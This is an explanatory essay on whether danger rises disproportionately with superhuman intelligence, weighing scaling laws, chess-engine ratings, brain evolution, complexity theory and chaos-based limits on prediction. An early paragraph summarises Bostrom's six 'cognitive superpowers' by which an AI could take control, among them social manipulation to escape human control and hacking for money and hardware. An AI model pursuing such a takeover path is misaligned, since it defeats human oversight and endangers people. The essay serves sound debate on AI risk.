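# Does superhuman intelligence bring disproportionately greater danger? Diminishing returns and the limits of prediction

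## What does it mean for danger to outgrow intelligence?

Superhuman intelligence is cognitive capability well above that of the best humans, either in one domain, such as chess, or in nearly all domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the broad kind "superintelligence" in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which describes machines with general intellectual capabilities "far outstripping those of humans". Many people who fear such machines think the danger would be far out of proportion to the difference in intelligence, much as humans threaten other animals far more than their brain sizes would suggest. Critics answer that further intelligence brings diminishing returns, because no mind can predict much of the future and changing the world takes more than thought.

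Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, illustrated the fear in 2007. MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence* describes humanity's ancestors as an observer might have seen them five million years ago: soft creatures without claws, armour or venom. Nobody watching would have expected them to smelt steel or edit DNA. Some people say that intelligence is no match for a gun, or ask where an AI would get money. Yudkowsky replies that humans invented both guns and money. This is good evidence that intelligence once led to enormous power. It is weaker evidence about what a further step above the human level would add, since the example is a whole species working over a very long time rather than a single mind.

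Bostrom made the idea more specific in *Superintelligence* (2014) by listing six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI could use to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, gives a use for each. Intelligence amplification lets the system improve itself. Strategizing helps it achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. Social manipulation helps it win support and escape human control, while hacking gets it hardware, money and infrastructure. Technology research would produce weapons and surveillance, and economic productivity would fund the rest. A system need not start with all six, since one that was strong at AI research might then develop social skills.

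The doubters come from several fields. The writer Richard Hanania argued that intelligence brings diminishing returns, and later published an exchange on the subject with the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom he considers one of the cleverest sceptics of AI doom. The technology writer Kevin Kelly raised five objections, the last of which is that intelligence is only one factor in progress. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel reproduces them in The Intrinsic Perspective. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, deny that AI will win control by "3-dimensional chess", meaning long-range scheming too deep for people to follow, though they warn that they state their claims more confidently than they can prove them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" in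 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), and expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations.

### Intelligence, power and danger

Part of the disagreement comes from using "intelligence" to mean power as well. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent man in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted that he had more or less defined power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

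The confusion matters because it can settle the dispute by accident. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, complained that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence brings a "correspondingly large increase in power". MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replied that this overstates Bostrom's view, or is trivial if "intelligence" just names a specific kind of power. MIRI was content to use the word roughly that way, to mean whatever power does not depend on an agent's physical strength or particular surroundings. But then nobody can ask how much power intelligence brings, because the answer is already in the definition.

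Intelligence is better defined as the ability to learn, to predict and to find actions that would reach goals, across many kinds of task, without including the ability to achieve those goals. Power is the ability to change the world to suit one's aims, by whatever means. Narayanan and Kapoor define power in nearly the same way and hold that power, not intelligence, matters for AI's effects. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes the passage where they say this in order to dispute it. Danger is the expected harm that a system could cause if its own aims, or its user's aims, were harmful.

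Intelligence, power and danger don't always occur together. The best chess engines have Elo ratings above 3600, against a human record of 2882, according to Tom Stafford in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, but no engine has any power outside chess. A head of government has a great deal of power and may have an unremarkable mind. Patel traces Trump's power to a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. A teenager with a box of matches in a dry forest has very little power to arrange the world as he would like, but he is dangerous because burning a forest is much easier than growing one.

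Danger in this sense is conditional on a system of superhuman intelligence existing, and on the system or the people directing it wanting to do harm. People dispute whether anyone will build such a system and whether it would have harmful aims. Hoel thinks true superintelligence is impossible, and Davis considers an understanding of ordinary human ethics one of the easier problems facing AI. Asking how danger grows with intelligence means assuming, without argument, that both conditions may be met, and then asking how much difference the intelligence would make.

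### The chain from thinking to harm

Intelligence does no damage directly. It has to pass through several stages, and the returns to more of it may be quite different at each:

1. From thinking to skill. Greater capability means better performance at particular tasks, such as proofs, forecasts or persuasion. Some tasks leave little room for it: nobody can be superhuman at noughts and crosses, which two careful children will always draw.
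2. From skill to successful plans. A plan strings many steps together in a world that also contains luck, opponents and facts that nobody can find out in advance.
3. From plans to power. The plan has to bring in money, machines, allies or authority, and other people often decide whether it does.
4. From power to harm. The damage depends on what the power can reach and on how well the victims can defend themselves or recover.

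A little arithmetic shows why it is not enough to find diminishing returns somewhere along the way. Call the elasticity of a link the percentage by which its output grows when its input grows by 1%. For small changes, the elasticity of the whole chain is the product of the four:

total elasticity = e₁ × e₂ × e₃ × e₄

If each of the four links had an elasticity of 0.8, a 1% gain in intelligence would add only about 0.4% to danger (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If the first three stayed at 0.8 and the last were 3, the same gain would add about 1.5%. These numbers are invented, and real elasticities surely aren't constant, but the example shows that one link with a high elasticity can outweigh three with low ones, and that one with an elasticity near zero can cancel the effect of the rest. The chain also runs backward, since a system that gains money or computers can use them to do more thinking.

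The third link is the easiest to overlook in arguments from human history. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers, calls intelligence the only advantage people have over lions, but concedes that a single human among a pack of lions, with no materials to work with, would die. That human has the same brain as other people, and only the surroundings differ. It replies that an AI would be luckier because it would have all of human civilisation to exploit. That may be true, but it is a claim about the AI's surroundings and needs its own evidence.

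### Three meanings of "disproportionate"

People who call the danger disproportionate may mean that it rises faster than some measure of capability. Whether it does depends on the measure. In the Elo chess rating system, for example, a lead of 400 points corresponds to expected odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 points to a hundred to one. The same player's advantage therefore rises ever more steeply when plotted against the rating, but in a straight line when plotted against the odds. So a claim that danger grows disproportionately, or that returns diminish, is incomplete without a stated scale.

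Speed is one part of capability that does have natural units. Davis remarks that a faster machine only saves time, because a machine a tenth as fast can do the same things if you wait ten times as long. MIRI answers that saving time is the worry, because an artificial scientist running at a million times human speed could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour. The arithmetic is right, but it covers only thinking. MIRI grants that if a discovery needs a new particle accelerator, building the accelerator may take longer than the thinking.

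A second possibility is that danger jumps at a threshold and changes little on either side of it. Bostrom's favourite comparison is of this sort. He argues that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity separated humans from other apes and led to a spectacular gain in power. Davis objects that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect, and he asks whether a supercomputer might stand to man as an elephant stands to a mouse. This is a fair point against the view that danger rises in steady proportion to intelligence, but not against a threshold, where a sudden rise follows a long flat stretch. The history of brains does not show whether another such step lies above the human level. It is not even clear that individual intelligence explains the last one. A participant in the reading group pointed out that most of humanity's capabilities arose over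 the past 20,000 years through accumulated culture, too quickly for a change in native intelligence to account for them.

Danger may instead depend on how much more capable a system is than its rivals, whatever its absolute level of capability. Bostrom's definition of superpowers fits this reading, because an ability counts as "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. A system that could overwhelm the defences of one decade might then be harmless in the next, because everyone would have systems like it. If all parties became more capable by the same amount, the danger from a gap would not increase, though the danger from steep growth would.

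### Can one scale hold every mind?

Kelly's first objection is that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. If he is right, it makes no sense to ask whether danger outgrows intelligence. Davis makes the more limited complaint that Bostrom's case for a rapid rise to superintelligence relies on treating intelligence as one number. In Bostrom's model, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals "optimization power" (the effort that goes into improving it) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve). This equation requires intelligence to be a quantity that can grow. Miles Brundage, in a review of Bostrom's book, quotes the economist Robin Hanson making a similar point. Hanson argues that since intelligence is only a name for being better at many mental tasks, there is "no one place to improve it", and he could not see how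 one project would pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

Bostrom had already granted much of this. MIRI points out that he offered the equations only as an illustration, and that he allowed for a profile of many abilities instead of a single value. He also wrote that people would learn almost nothing about what a future AI could do from knowing that its IQ was 6,455, because it might have special tricks for intelligence tests and few other abilities.

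It is possible to construct a single scale if one insists. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the "universal intelligence" of an agent π as its performance added up over all computable environments μ, with more weight on the simple ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V is the agent's expected reward in an environment and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight. The resulting score is well defined, though nobody can compute it exactly. But Hoel observes that Einstein and every other human would score rather low, because most possible problems are things like spotting two matching pixels on a television screen, so the score is not much use for judging how dangerous an agent is.

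Hoel also argues that nothing could score very high. He starts from the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which show that whatever an algorithm gains on one class of problems it loses on another. He generalises from them that no mind could be best at everything, just as no organism could outdo every other in every habitat. He admits that the theorems give equal weight to all possible problems. This is a large concession, because the real world presents only a small and orderly selection of them. One reader replied that the theorems do not stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of tasks. Hoel has since acknowledged that single AI systems now do well across many tasks, though he still rejects superintelligence. His principle makes a mind that is best at everything look implausible, but a mind could fall far short of that and still surpass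 people at strategy, science and persuasion.

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), an April Fools' Day paper, answers Kelly's objection with a mock proof that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One of its seven arguments is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, because it could refer to height, weight, volume, or even the logarithm of girth times the square of height. Any machine will be larger than people on some of these metrics and smaller on others, supposedly making talk of supersized machines confused. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, uses the same analogy in its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It argues that a jumbo jet is larger than a man, though it may be unclear whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is. Likewise, Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree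 shrew, though there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Einstein.

The parody shows that the objection would also rule out comparisons that are plainly valid. If one thing exceeds another on every dimension that matters, it ranks higher however the dimensions are weighted, and no common unit is needed. But the parody does not show that future AI will resemble the jet rather than the snake. MIRI expected general AI to specialise in some domains and neglect others, and noted that computers were already superhuman at chess and mental arithmetic but still subhuman at much else. Whether an AI with such uneven abilities is "more intelligent than humans" does depend on the weights.

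The critics are right that without an agreed scale, no one can say that a system is ten times as intelligent as a person, and that the claim that danger rises faster than intelligence has no definite content until someone names the measure. But their opponents are right that much of the fear doesn't depend on such a number. To say that a system has passed a threshold or is ahead of its rivals, we only need to rank it on the abilities that decide the outcome. If a system could out-plan, out-hack and out-persuade every human organisation at once, it would be far more intelligent in the way that matters for danger, even if nobody could say by what factor and even if it were poor at unrelated tasks such as following a scent.

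## Does each further gain in intelligence buy less?

The critics' best numbers concern the first link of the chain, between thinking and skill. Thinking here means the inputs to a mind, such as computation, search through possible moves or brain cells, and skill means performance at a task. Researchers have measured how much skill language models, the systems behind chatbots, gain from a given amount of computation, and the return looks very poor.

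The relation is a power law, in which error falls as computation raised to a small negative power. Suppose the power is −0.05:

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

Doubling the computation C then cuts the error by about 3.4%, and ten times the computation cuts it by 11%. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million times the computation. Halving it again takes another factor of a million.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured the exponent in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by training models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They scored each model by its loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the fragment of text (the "token") that actually comes next. Loss was proportional to computation raised to the power −0.050, over eight orders of magnitude of computation. Doubling the number of parameters alone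 lowered loss by about 5%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes such small exponents as diminishing returns.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that developers had been spending their computation badly. Given ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as much text. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at the same rate. Their model Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of an earlier one, Gopher, and learned from more than four times the text. It did better across a large range of tests for the same computation. They also fitted a formula with a floor, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

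L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible error, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can tell exactly how a sentence will continue. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Its corrected estimate of E is 1.82, with exponents of about 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for the amount of training text.

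With the corrected exponents and the best split between model size and training text, the part of the loss above the floor falls roughly as C^(−0.18). Halving that part takes about fifty times the computation, instead of a million times. But the same formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97, which is close enough to the floor that no increase in computation could lower it by more than 8%.

Loss is a poor guide to skill, so having little room left to reduce loss doesn't mean there is little room left to improve skill. Loss averages over all tokens equally, and most tokens are either easy to predict or impossible to predict. The few that require understanding, such as the diagnosis at the end of a case report, hardly affect the average. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss was only about 1.3% lower than Gopher's, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects,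 was more than seven points higher, at 67.5%.

### Steady gains from exponential inputs

Suppose every tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount to skill. Skill then grows with the logarithm of computation, so computation has diminishing returns. But if developers multiply their computation by a constant factor each year, skill rises by the same amount each year. Developers did multiply their inputs. The largest model in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, and two years later Hoffmann and colleagues listed one with 530 billion.

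Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tries to measure how capable models are. It estimates that models reach the top of any single test within one to three years, so its Capabilities Index combines many tests. The index gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty, and assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between them. On this index, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and its GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 155.1 that December, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with an estimated 8 points a year before April 2024, though Epoch AI warns that the data from before 2023 are very uncertain.

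This record shows no sign that skill has levelled off, but each unit of computation may still add less than it used to. The faster pace roughly coincides with the arrival of "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Models without that training improved by only 6 points a year. The index's rise therefore reflects both added computation and new methods, and it would probably slow if developers could no longer multiply their spending and found no new method to make up for it.

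### Two ways to have little headroom

Even a steady rise must stop where a task has no headroom, meaning no gap between the best human performance and the best possible. Some tasks have no headroom because they are as easy as noughts and crosses, and others because they are too hard for anyone to do well. No mind can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time, and chaos similarly limits some forecasts. Great intelligence has the most to add at tasks in between, where people do fairly well but still make many avoidable mistakes.

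It is hard to tell whether a task is impossible or whether nobody has learned to do it yet. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a sceptical essay, argued that each increase in intelligence makes the next one harder to achieve, and asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, later did exactly that, and reached superhuman play in less than 24 hours of practice. The writer Magnus Vinding cautions in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* that those hours drew on decades of work on hardware and algorithms. He is right that the skill took more effort than the practice time suggests, but there was still room to improve on human play.

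### Chess as a measured case

Chess has a long record of both human and machine skill. Garry Kasparov was rated 2795 when he lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* puts the best engine of 2016 at about 3358, and Stafford puts today's best above 3600. Measured from Kasparov's rating, engines gained about 30 points a year up to 2016 and only slightly fewer since. The comparison is rough, because engines earn their ratings mostly against one another, but progress doesn't seem to have flattened suddenly above the human level.

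Whether the gain per doubling of computation shrinks depends partly on the rating scale. If each doubling added 50 points, to use an invented figure, eight doublings (256 times the computation) would add 400 points and so multiply the expected odds by ten. The gain in points per doubling would be constant, but the odds would grow only as about C^0.42, where C is the amount of computation, so each extra unit of computation would improve them by less than the one before. No fixed gain per doubling could last forever, because two players who rarely make mistakes will draw. Gregory Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability* that engine tournaments have to begin from unbalanced positions, since the weaker engine would keep drawing with the stronger from the normal starting position.

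Draws also make the best-known match between chess engines hard to interpret. AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 28 games out of 100 and drew the other 72, which Vinding calls clear progress but not an enormous leap. That score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points, and Vinding notes that this version of Stockfish was a year old and not running on the best hardware. At shogi, or Japanese chess, AlphaZero won 90 games, lost 8 and drew 2 against another program, which corresponds to a lead of about 400 points. The two opponents may not have been equally strong, but the 72 draws could mean either that AlphaZero was only a little better than Stockfish or that chess gives a better player few chances to win.

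A handicap gets round this problem by giving the weaker player extra material at the start. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) that when computers first beat the champion, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put humans back ahead. He puts the handicap needed today at 2.4 pawns. The third pawn has taken somewhat longer than the first two, but he thinks it too early to call this a plateau. He rounds the gap up to three pawns, which he equates to about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. These figures can only be approximate, because the handicap needed depends on how long the players have to think. A grandmaster with hours to think can protect an extra knight better than one with three minutes.

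If the figure is about right, top human play falls at least 2.4 pawns short of perfect play, because a perfect player could do no worse than the engines. We can infer much less from it about how far the engines themselves fall short. Giving odds doesn't quite test perfection either. Once a position is theoretically lost, every move loses against a perfect opponent, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer one to another. An engine that wins from there does so by setting problems that a human will probably get wrong. Handicaps could therefore grow because engines get better at exploiting human weaknesses, without coming any closer to perfect play. The handicap must have a limit, since with a large enough advantage even a fallible player can exchange pieces and win.

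So the size of the machines' advantage depends on how we measure it. Lewis observes that the best engines would never lose to a human, even over millions of games, yet few people would call them infinitely better at chess. Much of their dominance comes from avoiding clear mistakes. An advantage of three pawns is large, but a human champion could imagine it.

### Why did brains stop growing?

Human evolution seems to offer evidence of diminishing returns outside computing. If intelligence made humans dominant, natural selection should have kept enlarging brains for as long as larger brains were an advantage. Brains stopped growing, so perhaps the gains from more intelligence had run out near the present human level.

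But selection stops favouring larger brains once the drawbacks of a slight increase in size match the benefits, and this could happen while the benefits are still large. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. The brain uses 15 to 20% of the body's energy and competes for it with other organs and the immune system. An individual can also copy a cleverer neighbour's inventions without having a larger brain. The size of a computer isn't limited by birth, and its owner can buy more electricity. Chips, cooling and other needs also cost money, but there is no reason for these costs to become prohibitive at the level of ability where brains stopped growing.

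Human evolution also shows little sign that returns fell sharply on the way to the human level. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which treats returns on cognitive investment as the central question about self-improving AI, argues that later steps toward the modern human brain did not take vastly more evolutionary time than earlier ones. This evidence does not show whether returns fall beyond the human level.

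Gwern accepts that returns per neuron fall. A house mouse has 71 million neurons and a fly about 250,000, but it is hard to argue that the mouse is 284 times as intelligent. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse, and a human, with 86 billion, has 113 times as many as a cat. Gwern argues that humans nevertheless transformed the planet, so diminishing returns to neurons did not prevent very large consequences. However, neuron count is a crude measure. Elephants have 267 billion neurons, three times the human number, and use many of them to run an enormous body. How a brain uses its neurons evidently matters too, and the count alone cannot show how much a better design would gain.

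### The argument from computational complexity

Computational complexity theory studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If a problem takes 2^n steps at size n, a machine a million times faster can solve an instance only about 20 units larger in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. If it takes n² steps, the same machine can solve one a thousand times larger. Critics infer that a superhuman intelligence would solve only slightly larger problems than people do, because the work for many useful problems grows exponentially.

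The software engineer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, applied this reasoning to the design of minds. If the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself (√2 is about 70% of 2). Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself and get 100%. One comment on the sceptical essay about intelligence explosions gives the example of laying out a circuit board, which involves a version of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities). No known method solves every case of this problem quickly.

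Gwern's main reply is that the theorems concern exact solutions to the worst cases, which people rarely need. Programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest. The theory also leaves out constant factors, such as how fast a machine runs, so two agents can face the same steep growth in the computation needed and still perform very differently. An agent can also get more computers or change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that sees poorly can manage well if someone paints lines on the floor. *10 quick takes about AGI* likewise holds that complexity theory sets no practical bounds on AI or human capabilities.

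Gwern is right that complexity theory ranks problems, not the agents who try to solve them. Go is extremely hard in the technical sense, yet machines play it far better than people. But the city tour is also evidence for diminishing returns, because no planner, however intelligent, could shorten that route by even a twentieth of 1%. And some problems seem to be hard in typical cases as well as the worst ones. Modern encryption relies on them, and a superhuman mind might be no better than an ordinary computer at guessing a well-chosen key.

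A spy can read an encrypted message without guessing the key, though. Gwern notes that, according to leaked documents, the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post, planted hardware bugs, stole keys and exploited faults in common software. An agent with little room to improve at breaking ciphers may therefore still have a lot of room to improve at reading encrypted messages. A ceiling on performance at one task limits an agent only if no easier task achieves the same goal.

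### The problem of units

All these comparisons depend on how one measures skill. If a program's accuracy rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, the first gain is 9 percentage points and the second is only 0.9. But each gain cuts the error rate to a tenth, and the average number of steps between errors goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000. All three measures rank the versions of the program in the same order, but returns diminish when measured by accuracy, stay constant when measured by the logarithm of the error rate, and grow when measured by the number of steps between errors.

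Lewis finds the same problem in measurements of AI progress. Epoch AI's index rises in a nearly straight line. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. This "time horizon" rises exponentially. Lewis argues that the two graphs show essentially the same progress on different vertical axes. If hours of human work were the true unit of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would exceed all earlier progress combined. Epoch's analysis uses the logarithm of the time horizon, which makes progress look roughly linear.

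The index also has no natural units. Epoch assumes that an S-shaped curve relates capability to test scores. Under that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a test counts as one unit, and a rise from 27% to 88% counts as three. Lewis points out that other curves fit the data equally well and would space the models differently. The broad trend and the order of the models would remain. But a claim that progress is slowing or accelerating requires equal steps on the scale to represent equal gains in ability, and the size of the steps depends on which curve Epoch assumes.

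Some scales do have a meaning outside the test, and on those one can ask whether returns diminish. Expected odds are a reasonable measure of skill at chess, since the purpose of playing is to win, and hours of work are a reasonable measure of what an employer gets from an AI system. If a system's time horizon doubles each time its computation doubles, the returns in hours are constant. If the horizon more than doubles, the returns are increasing, even if the loss falls by only a few percent.

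## How far ahead can any intelligence predict?

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence, now called Laplace's demon, that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything in the universe at one instant. If it could also analyse this information, he wrote, nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. If the world were as predictable as Laplace supposed, a more intelligent mind could always predict further ahead, with no limit short of perfect prediction.

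In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos theory to answer Laplace. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Such a system can still be deterministic, so that someone who knew its present state exactly could predict its future exactly. But with approximate knowledge, even approximate predictions are possible only for a while. No one can have exact knowledge, because instruments have finite precision, calculations involve rounding, and heat keeps every atom in random motion.

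A simple example of this is a rule that multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten and drops whatever comes before the decimal point. Applied repeatedly, it turns 0.3718… into 0.718…, then 0.18…. The rule involves no randomness, but anyone who knows only the first twelve digits of the starting number knows nothing about its value after twelve steps. Measuring the starting number ten times as precisely gives one more digit, which extends the prediction by one step.

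More generally, an error that starts at size d and grows at rate r reaches d × e^(rt) after time t. A forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some intolerable size D. Setting the two equal gives the prediction horizon:

t = (1/r) × ln(D/d)

Because of the logarithm, cutting the starting error to a tenth adds about 2.3/r to the horizon, however small the error was. If the error starts at a thousandth of the intolerable size, doubling the horizon means reducing it to a millionth. A more intelligent forecaster could make d smaller with better instruments or by getting more out of existing ones, but it could not change r just by observing. Heninger and Johnson note that weather forecasts have improved roughly linearly over time, and guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder.

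### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) works out the horizon for an idealised game of pinball. A ball moves at constant speed over a flat, frictionless board, between three round disks of radius R = 2 cm that stand L = 5 cm apart. Imagine two possible paths for the ball, side by side and a tiny distance b apart. Because the disk is curved, they meet its surface at angles that differ by at least b/R, in radians, and bounce off in directions that differ by twice as much. After the 5 cm to the next disk, the gap between them is at least

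b × 2L/R = 5b

So each bounce multiplies the error by about five. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, the size of an atom, becomes 10⁻¹⁰ × 5¹² m, or about 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody could say whether the ball would hit or miss the next disk. With a starting error of a tenth of a millimetre, the prediction fails after three or four bounces. Measuring a thousand times as precisely extends the prediction by about four bounces (ln 1000 / ln 5 ≈ 4.3).

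AI Impacts overstates Heisenberg's uncertainty principle when it cites it to present the size of an atom as an absolute limit on precision. Under the principle, fixing an object's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain, but this matters much less for heavy objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, the starting error could be as small as roughly 10⁻¹⁷ m, ten million times smaller than an atom. That improvement would extend the prediction by only ten bounces, though, and the atoms in the disks vibrate by far more than 10⁻¹⁷ m anyway.

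Outside disturbances also reduce how far ahead anyone can predict. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what a superintelligence could not know, recounts two calculations by the physicist Michael Berry. The gravity of people standing near a billiard table would make the paths of ideal balls uncertain after six or seven collisions. In a box of gas, the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would ruin prediction after about fifty collisions, so a forecaster would need to know about that electron as well as the gas.

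The calculation shows a limit on predicting the ball's path, not on players' scores. Heninger acknowledges that good players mostly keep the ball away from the disks. Critics in the discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball* accept his mathematics but deny that it limits how skilled a player can be.

### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Weather is the best-studied chaotic system of practical importance. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual estimate of a two-week limit to Charney and colleagues, who found in 1966 that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Later work has moved the limit only modestly. Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting the error in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth of its current size would extend useful forecasts outside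 the tropics from about 10 days to about 15. By the horizon formula, that gain implies that errors double about every day and a half. Other researchers ran a detailed model twice from almost identical states and found that the difference between the runs stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made a stronger claim in 1969, which *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) revisits. In a fluid with eddies of many sizes, he proposed, there may be a horizon that no reduction of the starting error can lengthen. Errors in small eddies spread to larger ones, and small eddies turn over faster. Suppose an error takes one day to spread from eddies half the size of a storm to the storm itself, and that each step further down takes 63% as long, which is the ratio in the standard theory of turbulence. An error that starts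 in infinitely small eddies then reaches the storm in

1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + … ≈ 2.7 days

If the atmosphere behaves like this, the logarithmic formula is too generous, because better measurement eventually buys nothing at all.

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, a model that learned to forecast from records of past weather. They took a standard reconstruction of the atmosphere at 732 moments in 2020, ran GraphCast forward from each, and compared the forecast with the weather that followed. Then they calculated how changes to the starting state would affect the error, adjusted the state slightly to reduce it, and repeated the process many times. They began with two days of weather and gradually lengthened the period to 14 days, or to 32 days for 61 of the forecasts.

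The adjusted starting states reduced the squared error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In the subset, forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern remained useful for 27.5 days and had some detectable skill for 33. The adjustments were about as large as the errors that such reconstructions normally contain. This suggests that knowing the current state of the atmosphere slightly better could double the horizon. But Vonich and Hakim chose the adjustments with hindsight, and they have no method for finding them before the weather happens. Their version of GraphCast also leaves out small-scale weather, where Lorenz expected the errors that limit prediction to start.

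The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21% on the fourth day, when GraphCast's was 62%. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) investigated this with 36 forecasts from 2017. Adjusting only the starting state cut GraphCast's error over ten days by 79%, and adjusting only the model cut it by 76%. When Vonich and Hakim accepted just the changes to the starting state that also helped Pangu-Weather, GraphCast's forecasts improved by only 31% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%.

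The improvement shared by both models is the most likely to come from a more accurate picture of the atmosphere, although the models could also share mistakes. Vonich and Hakim now doubt their earlier reading of the 30-day result because they cannot separate real correction from overfitting, which means adjusting a forecast to match one known outcome without learning anything general. The two-week limit is therefore less certain than it once seemed, but nobody has shown how to beat it in a real forecast.

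### Unpredictable for other reasons

Chaos is only one reason the future is hard to predict, and intelligence helps to different degrees with the others. Sometimes the information is missing because nobody recorded it or something destroyed it. A better mind could infer more from the traces that remain, but *The Structure of Opacity* points out that it could not recover information that no longer exists. Some processes also seem predictable only by running them step by step. Extra intelligence may find a shortcut that people missed, but usually nobody can tell in advance whether one exists.

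A secret is different, because somebody already has the information. An AI that could not deduce a general's plans might still learn them by reading his messages or bribing his staff. A coin toss is also partly a matter of missing information. One commenter on the pinball post observes that a toss may be pure chance to a person but predictable to a robot that watches the coin with a high-speed camera.

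People can also change their behavior because someone has predicted it. A public forecast can move a market or alter how many people vote. If traders discover a pattern in share prices, they trade on it until it disappears. In a contest, a person or an animal may gain by being hard to predict. Nautilus' *Your Brain Is on the Brink of Chaos* describes how a moth's neurons fire more erratically as a bat approaches, until the moth flies in fits and starts that are hard to follow.

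Such reactions don't always defeat the forecaster, who could keep the forecast private or adjust it to allow for its own effect. Suppose that announcing a turnout of 60% would produce a turnout of 56%, announcing 50% would produce 54%, and turnout responds in a straight line between them. Announcing 55% would then produce 55%. Finding that figure requires understanding how people will respond, rather than measuring anything more precisely.

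### What remains predictable

Forecasters can often predict a chaotic system's average behavior even when they cannot predict what it will do on a given day. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Similarly, the pressure of a gas is easy to predict even though the path of a single molecule is hopeless to predict. Physical constraints such as conservation of energy also hold however chaotic the motion is. Heninger and Johnson expect that a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such regularities.

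Sometimes the statistics are unpredictable too. The averages may drift chaotically, or the system may have several quite different patterns of behaviour and settle into one depending on tiny details of how it starts. Past frequencies are then a poor guide to what comes next.

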